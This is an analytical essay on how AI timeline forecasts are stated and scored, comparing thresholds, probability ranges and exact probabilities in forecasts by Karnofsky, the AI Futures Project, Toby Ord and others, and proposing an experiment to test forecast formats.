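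A lower bound was enough for the decision. Karnofsky wrote that AI risk would probably have been a focus area without this view, but that the view justified its high priority. He also defined "nontrivial likelihood" by these bounds, so readers didn't have to guess its meaning the way Kennedy had to with "a fair chance".

Karnofsky gave little weight to surveys of experts, because most respondents seemed to answer off the cuff. The survey he found most useful, by Müller and Bostrom, asked researchers by what years they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answers in the TOP100 group were 2024, 2050 and 2070, according to the version posted as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025). At least half of that group therefore saw a 10% chance or more by 2024, and also by 2036, since the chance of arrival cannot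 fall as the deadline moves later.

Five years later, Karnofsky gave nearly the same bound in *Forecasting transformative AI*. He put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. This time he made no statement about the bound's robustness, so it reads as a partial report of a number. That number is between 10% and about 50%, because the chance by 2036 can't be higher than the chance by 2060. A constant annual chance from 2021 that reached 50% by 2060 would imply about 23% by 2036. Karnofsky's own figure may have been lower, because he thought steady economic growth was a reason to doubt forecasts of 2036 and earlier in particular.

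Karnofsky also put the odds at 15–30% that our century will prove the most important one "in one sense or another". The two ends of this range probably refer to different claims. If transformative AI arrives this century, he sees at least a 50% chance that humans will soon stop being the main force in world events. If that happens, he sees at least a 50% chance that whatever replaces them can build a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Multiplying by his 2/3 chance of transformative AI this century gives at least 2/3 × 1/2 = 33% for the weaker claim and at least 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 17% for the stronger one, which are close to the ends of the range. The range also omits "at least", which makes 30% look like a maximum.

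### Scoring the 2016 bound

Karnofsky's 20-year period ends in May 2036. The table shows how the bounds would score under each outcome, first with threshold scores and then with the Brier score for two numbers that a listener might substitute for "at least 10%".

| How a scorer treats the claim | Transformative AI arrives in time | It doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| "At least 10%", threshold score (higher is better) | +0.90 | −0.10 |
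| "At least 1%", threshold score (higher is better) | +0.99 | −0.01 |
| Exactly 10%, Brier score (lower is better) | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Midpoint, 55%, Brier score (lower is better) | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Because Karnofsky chose the thresholds, the weaker claim scores better whether or not the forecast event happens. The scores are meaningful only when compared with those of people who answered at the same threshold. A sceptic who said "below 10%" in 2016 will score 0 in either case, so Karnofsky will finish 0.9 ahead if the event happens and 0.1 behind if it doesn't.

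An arrival by 2036 would distinguish a 1% forecast from a 10% forecast much better than a non-arrival. Arrival is ten times as probable under the 10% forecast, so it would count heavily against the 1% forecast. Non-arrival is 99% likely under the 1% forecast and 90% likely under the 10% forecast, so it would only slightly favour the 1% forecast.

Neither outcome directly tests what Karnofsky said about a thorough investigation, but later investigations come closer. In 2021 Karnofsky described a report on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The report estimates the probability someone should give to AGI if they knew only how long people had been trying to build it, how much they had invested, and that they hadn't succeeded. For AGI by 2036, the estimate was 1% to 18%, with a best guess of 8%. The best guess is above one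 of Karnofsky's bounds and just below the other, but the method deliberately ignores nearly everything known about AI, so the report is far from a maximally thorough investigation.

The report's format is good because it gives readers a best guess as well as a range. In this case the best guess added little, since it is close to the range's midpoint of 9.5%.

### "Above 10%", "35–65%" and "under 50%"

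In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10%. This was a personal estimate, and the bound doesn't show whether Hubinger meant 12% or 40%. Listeners tend to guess a number near the threshold, but 10% is a common dividing line in arguments about AI risk, and a speaker who chooses it for that reason reveals less about their own estimate.

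Whoever summarises a survey can also choose the threshold. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that three quarters of one group of forecasters gave over a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. Epoch AI picked the 10% threshold, so the usual inference from a speaker's choice of words doesn't apply.

The 35–65% chance that Lifland and colleagues gave in November 2026 probably shows how much their individual forecasts differed. Members of their group, the AI Futures Project, publish separate forecasts. Just before giving the range, they write that "all of us" expect an earlier milestone, and they contrast this with the previous forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who had expected that milestone soonest. If the six authors each had a number, with 35% the lowest and 65% the highest, their average must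 lie between 40% and 60%. If all six instead suspended judgement between 35% and 65%, they would have no individual numbers to average.

The earlier milestone is a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI good enough that a company would rather keep it than a team of the best human researchers. The six authors wrote that it would "likely" arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development, which implies a chance above 50%. Mowshowitz (2026) disagreed in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, putting the chance "under 50%" but "not so far under 50%".

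The two forecasts could be close despite sounding opposed, with one side at 55% and the other at 45%. Anyone can score them at the 50% threshold by the end of 2027. The group will gain or lose half a point and Mowshowitz will score 0, unless a deliberate slowdown cancels the comparison. Mowshowitz also sets a lower bound for other people's forecasts, calling it a clear mistake not to have "an importantly non-zero chance" of superintelligence in 2027. He treats that chance as enough to affect planning, so he considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or if it fails when nothing happens that year.

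### How the question changes the answer

Most figures on AI timelines come from surveys, and the answers depend heavily on the question asked. Grace, Korzekwa and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every possible task by 2047, and a 50% chance of all occupations becoming fully automatable by 2116. Machines that can do every task better than people can presumably do every job, so the date for jobs should be no later than the date for tasks. Instead, it was 69 years later, and in the 2022 survey the gap was 104 years.

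Researchers can also ask for the same forecast in two ways. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* explains that half of the respondents estimated the probability of a milestone by a given year, while the other half named the year by which it would have a given probability. For a simple summary, AI Impacts recommends saying that experts think full automation is "most likely" to become feasible between 2048 and 2103. This range is better than a single median year, but it has no stated confidence level, so nobody could use it to check calibration.

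*Imprecise Probability I*, an online post, quotes a forecaster who has tried both formats on questions about AI. People give earlier dates when asked for the years at which an event reaches 10%, 50% and 90% than when asked for its probability in 10, 20 and 50 years. The post suggests that imprecise belief could explain this. Suppose Maya's belief about a milestone looks like this:

| Deadline | Lower probability | Upper probability |
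|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 10% | 30% |
| 2046 | 30% | 50% |
| 2056 | 50% | 70% |

If someone asks when the chance reaches 50%, Maya may name 2046, the first year for which 50% is in her range. If someone asks for the chance by 2046, she may give 30%, the low end of her range for that year. Her answers look contradictory, although her belief hasn't changed.

The post offers this explanation only as a possibility, and another of the forecaster's observations doesn't fit it. People asked only for the 10% year give a different answer from people asked for the 10%, 50% and 90% years together, though Maya's range would be the same in both cases. People probably take the other numbers in a question as hints about what answer is sensible, and "10, 20 and 50 years" contains such hints too. Researchers could separate the two explanations by also asking people for their lower and upper probabilities. If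 the post is right, the dates people name should follow their upper probabilities and the percentages they give should follow their lower ones.

A few extreme answers can also shift an average more when people give a year than when they give a percentage, because a percentage cannot exceed 100 but a year can be thousands of years away. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) describes a survey in which people predicted the views of AI researchers and of the public about when AI will have subjective experience. Among AI researchers predicting their colleagues' views, 269 gave a percentage for a fixed date, with a median of 50% and an average of 44%. Another 248 gave a year, with a median of about 2050 and an average of 2074. When members of the public predicted the public's view, the median year was 2050 and the average 2118.

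A condition in the question can also change the headline year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a poll from April and May 2026 in which AGI meant affordable AI that beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Experts gave the probability that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such AI exists, and then gave a year assuming that this happens. Their median probability was 80%. On that assumption, their median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave a median probability of 80%, and their median year was 2047.

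Multiplying 50% by the 80% gives about a 40% chance by 2050, although the institute's heading, "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", sounds like a 50% chance. The same calculation gives 20% by 2039, 50% by about 2057 or 2058, and 60% by 2065. These figures are rough because the two medians may come from different people. The question is also partly about the panel's future opinions, so an expert could expect AGI by 2045 and still expect colleagues to argue about it until 2055.

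### The dispute over *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman during 2027. The models supporting it produce exact probabilities for the date of each milestone. In online discussions of the project, DiGiovanni objected that the evidence doesn't justify such exactness.

A forecaster can spread the date of AGI from 2027 to 2070 and still claim to know exactly when the chance passes 50%. DiGiovanni doubts that claim because AGI has no close precedent, forecasters get almost no feedback on their intuitions about it, and well-informed people still disagree. He would keep every median date that he has no reason to rule out, but not every date is acceptable to him. Asked to choose between 2030 and 2060, he trusts the intuition that AI is moving too fast for 2060.

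In the November 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways. Extending the trend in how much staff say AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. Extending other trends gave dates from July to December 2027. Their main model gave February 2027, once they kept only the simulated histories that matched METR's estimate of current progress. They noted that mid-2028 could be too early if staff exaggerate the speed-up, or too late if the trend is too cautious.

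Someone who can't rank these methods could say only that the median lies between February 2027 and mid-2028. They couldn't say whether arrival in 2027 is more likely than not, because a median in mid-2028 implies that it isn't. Lifland and colleagues weighed the methods and called arrival in 2027 "likely".

An author of the scenario agreed with DiGiovanni that nobody can determine the inputs precisely, but thought the work was valuable because it provides a framework and shows readers the reasoning behind the authors' beliefs. DiGiovanni replied that if those beliefs are imprecise, an imprecise numerical forecast would be more transparent. That seems right about the beliefs but less clearly so about the reasoning, since readers can change an input in an exact model and see how the date changes.

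Other forecasters replied that DiGiovanni's argument applies to any unprecedented event, and that people have predicted increasingly unfamiliar events reasonably well. DiGiovanni accepts that familiarity is a matter of degree and thinks ranges should widen gradually as events become less familiar. Track records show that people can make somewhat precise forecasts in some fields, but the two sides disagree about how far this ability extends.

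The most practical objection to acting on probability ranges is that it lowers expected value. Critics say a range covering every reasonable opinion about AI would run from nearly 0% to nearly 100% and leave anyone using it unable to act. DiGiovanni replies that ranges need not be so wide for everyday goals, and that his rule does not favour inaction because it treats inaction like any other option.

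Suppose a funder's best guess is that project A will produce 80 units of benefit and project B 70, but the range for A runs from 60 to 90. A funder who uses the best guess picks A. A funder who uses the range may pick either, and would lose 5 units on average by tossing a coin. But that loss is calculated from the best guesses, and DiGiovanni doubts that they carry information. If they don't, choosing by them does no better than tossing a coin. To settle the disagreement, the two sides would need evidence on whether the way forecasters lean within their ranges is right more often than chance.

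Forecasters' revisions are weak evidence that their earlier numbers were arbitrary, because a forecaster may be responding to new evidence. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would value above all its human software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. Lifland's moved by a similar amount. Mowshowitz thinks many of the revisions in November were late, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving.

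Revisions without new evidence are more awkward for defenders of exact numbers. A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* compared their own medians with those in the update, then corrected the comparison after more thought, adding, "My views aren't that stable on reflection". DiGiovanni would expect this. A defender of exact numbers could answer that the commenter's forecast had low resilience and that the commenter should have said so.

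### Broad distributions

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that most people should hold a wide spread of dates rather than short or long timelines. Informed people disagree so much that anyone with a narrow spread must think their equals are very unlikely to see things more clearly. Many of those people also have wide spreads. For example, Kokotajlo, who has a reputation for short timelines, thought 2028 the most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

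Ord thinks listeners would take "four years" to mean roughly three to five years. A policymaker who understood the whole forecast would say that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen, which Ord considers closer to the truth. The forecast gave 28% to the current American presidential term, 35% to the next, 13% to the one after and 24% to later terms. Planning only for the most likely term would ignore nearly two thirds of the probability.

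The title of *AI 2027* refers to the year its authors had considered most likely. Their medians were somewhat later, as they explained in a note added in November 2025. Ord expects some people to call the forecast discredited if 2027 passes without the events it describes.

Ord's position is easy to confuse with DiGiovanni's, but Ord, unlike DiGiovanni, uses exact probabilities. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. The range is for the time until transformative AI arrives, and it contains exact probabilities, such as a 10% chance within three years. Ord uses an exact probability to decide whether to write a book that would take five years to have an effect. With a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI comes first, the book keeps 80% of its expected value. If Ord could only bound that chance between 10% and 40%, the book would keep 60% to 90% of its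 value, and Ord couldn't say whether it beat an alternative worth 70% of the book's original expected value.

Wide spreads also tempt listeners to pick a convenient date. Ord worries that ministers will do this if they hear that any date is credible. He compares them to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The comparison works because the mayor has a single probability and can't quote the low end of a range.

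### Three tests of an honest forecast

No forecast format is best for all three things people may want when they ask forecasters to be honest about AI. They may want the forecast to match what the forecaster believes, to show how little the forecaster knows, or to give them something they can hold the forecaster to later.

| Format | Does it match the belief? | Does it show ignorance? | Can others hold the author to it? |
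|---|---|---|---|
| One probability | Yes, if the forecaster has one | No | Yes |
| One probability with its resilience | Yes, if the forecaster has one | Yes | Yes, and they can also check how far it moves |
| "Above 10%", threshold chosen by the forecaster | Yes, for nearly any belief | Barely | Weakly |
| "Above 10%", threshold set by the asker | Yes, unless the forecaster's range includes 10% | No | Yes, at that threshold |
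| "35% to 65%" | Yes, if the belief is a range | Yes, but not whose or what kind | Barely |
| A spread of dates with exact probabilities | Yes, if the forecaster has all those numbers | Yes, about the date | Yes, as the years pass |
| One year, or a detailed story | Rarely | No | Yes, often more than the author intended |

Forecasters can easily believe a bound they chose themselves because it commits them to so little. Karnofsky's 2016 version conveys the forecaster's ignorance much better than most bounds, because he gives the robustness of each threshold. It doesn't make him much more accountable, since checking it would take a maximally thorough investigation, which nobody can carry out.

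A spread of dates is the hardest kind of forecast to give honestly, because it requires a probability for every year. Many people in the dementia survey couldn't give a probability for even one event. The spread also shows only uncertainty about the date, so Ord's readers can't tell whether a few hours of argument would change his median of 2038. He could fix that by also stating how far he expects the median to move.

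One advantage of exact forecasts is that forecasters can learn from them. In August 2026 Kokotajlo's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. By November Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's report that the factor was 1.7. A forecast of 4% for an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.92, close to the worst possible. The authors called the speed-up very unexpected and listed ways in which their model might be wrong. A range of 0% to 60% would have given them no reason to look for errors in the model.

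*AI 2027* was specific enough to grade in the same way. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on its measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. The first estimate averaged over categories, and averaging over individual predictions would have given 75% from the start. Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own forecast, which left room for such choices, but readers could see the choices and disagree.

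Exact forecasts also make the members of a panel easy to compare. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter at 30%. If the answer is yes, the Brier scores are 0.04 for 81%, 0.16 for 60% and 0.49 for 30%; if it is no, they are 0.66, 0.36 and 0.09. An expert who said "30% to 81%" would have no clear score in either case.

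Publishing only the spread between experts would also have left out much of the panel's uncertainty. Murphy and colleagues found that, across all questions, about half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

Near-term results can show whether forecasters tend to overestimate or underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated the pace the most, AI experts had also underestimated it, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Epoch AI found that the median forecasts for most tests of AI research skills in 2025 were about right. These results don't commit anyone to a particular forecast for 2036, but a person who always underestimates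 the next year's progress should probably move their longer-term forecasts earlier too.

### An experiment that could settle part of the dispute

Surveys have compared asking for dates with asking for probabilities, but no experiment seems to have randomly assigned some AI forecasters to give one number and others to give bounds. Such an experiment could test each kind of honesty and the claims on which DiGiovanni and his critics disagree.

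Researchers could recruit 600 AI researchers and experienced forecasters and assign them at random to three groups. One group would give a single probability for each question, one would give a lower and an upper limit, and one would say whether their probability was above or below thresholds drawn by a computer. Most questions, such as whether a model will pass a certain score on a test, should resolve within months, and a few should be about 2036. If answers varied as much as the percentages in the subjective experience survey (standard deviation 26 points), about 170 people per group would be enough to detect an average difference of 8 points. Dates would be a poor choice for this comparison because the years in that survey had a standard deviation of 161, so detecting a ten-year difference in the average would take about 4,000 people per group.

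A month later, everyone would answer in all three formats, after half of each group had read a briefing on recent evidence. The researchers could then check the following:

- whether a person's number falls inside their own limits, which tests whether the reports match a stable belief
- how far numbers move without the briefing, which measures how unsettled they are, and how much further they move with it, which measures resilience
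- whether officials who see only the reports can predict those movements, which tests whether a format shows ignorance
- how each group scores at the random thresholds once the questions resolve, which tests accountability.

The most useful part would be forced choices, where the researchers ask for "above" or "below" even when a threshold falls inside someone's limits. If DiGiovanni is right about a type of question, these answers should do no better than a coin toss. They should do better if his critics are right that the best guess inside the range carries information.

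The advantage would be small. If the threshold is 50% and the real chances are 10 percentage points away from it, forecasters who always choose the correct side would beat a coin toss by 0.05 points per question. The researchers would need nearly 200 independent questions to detect that difference reliably. AI forecasters could answer that many within a few years, but only if the questions were short-term. For questions about 2036, the experiment could show how firmly people hold their forecasts, and whether the format changes them, well before anyone knows who was right.
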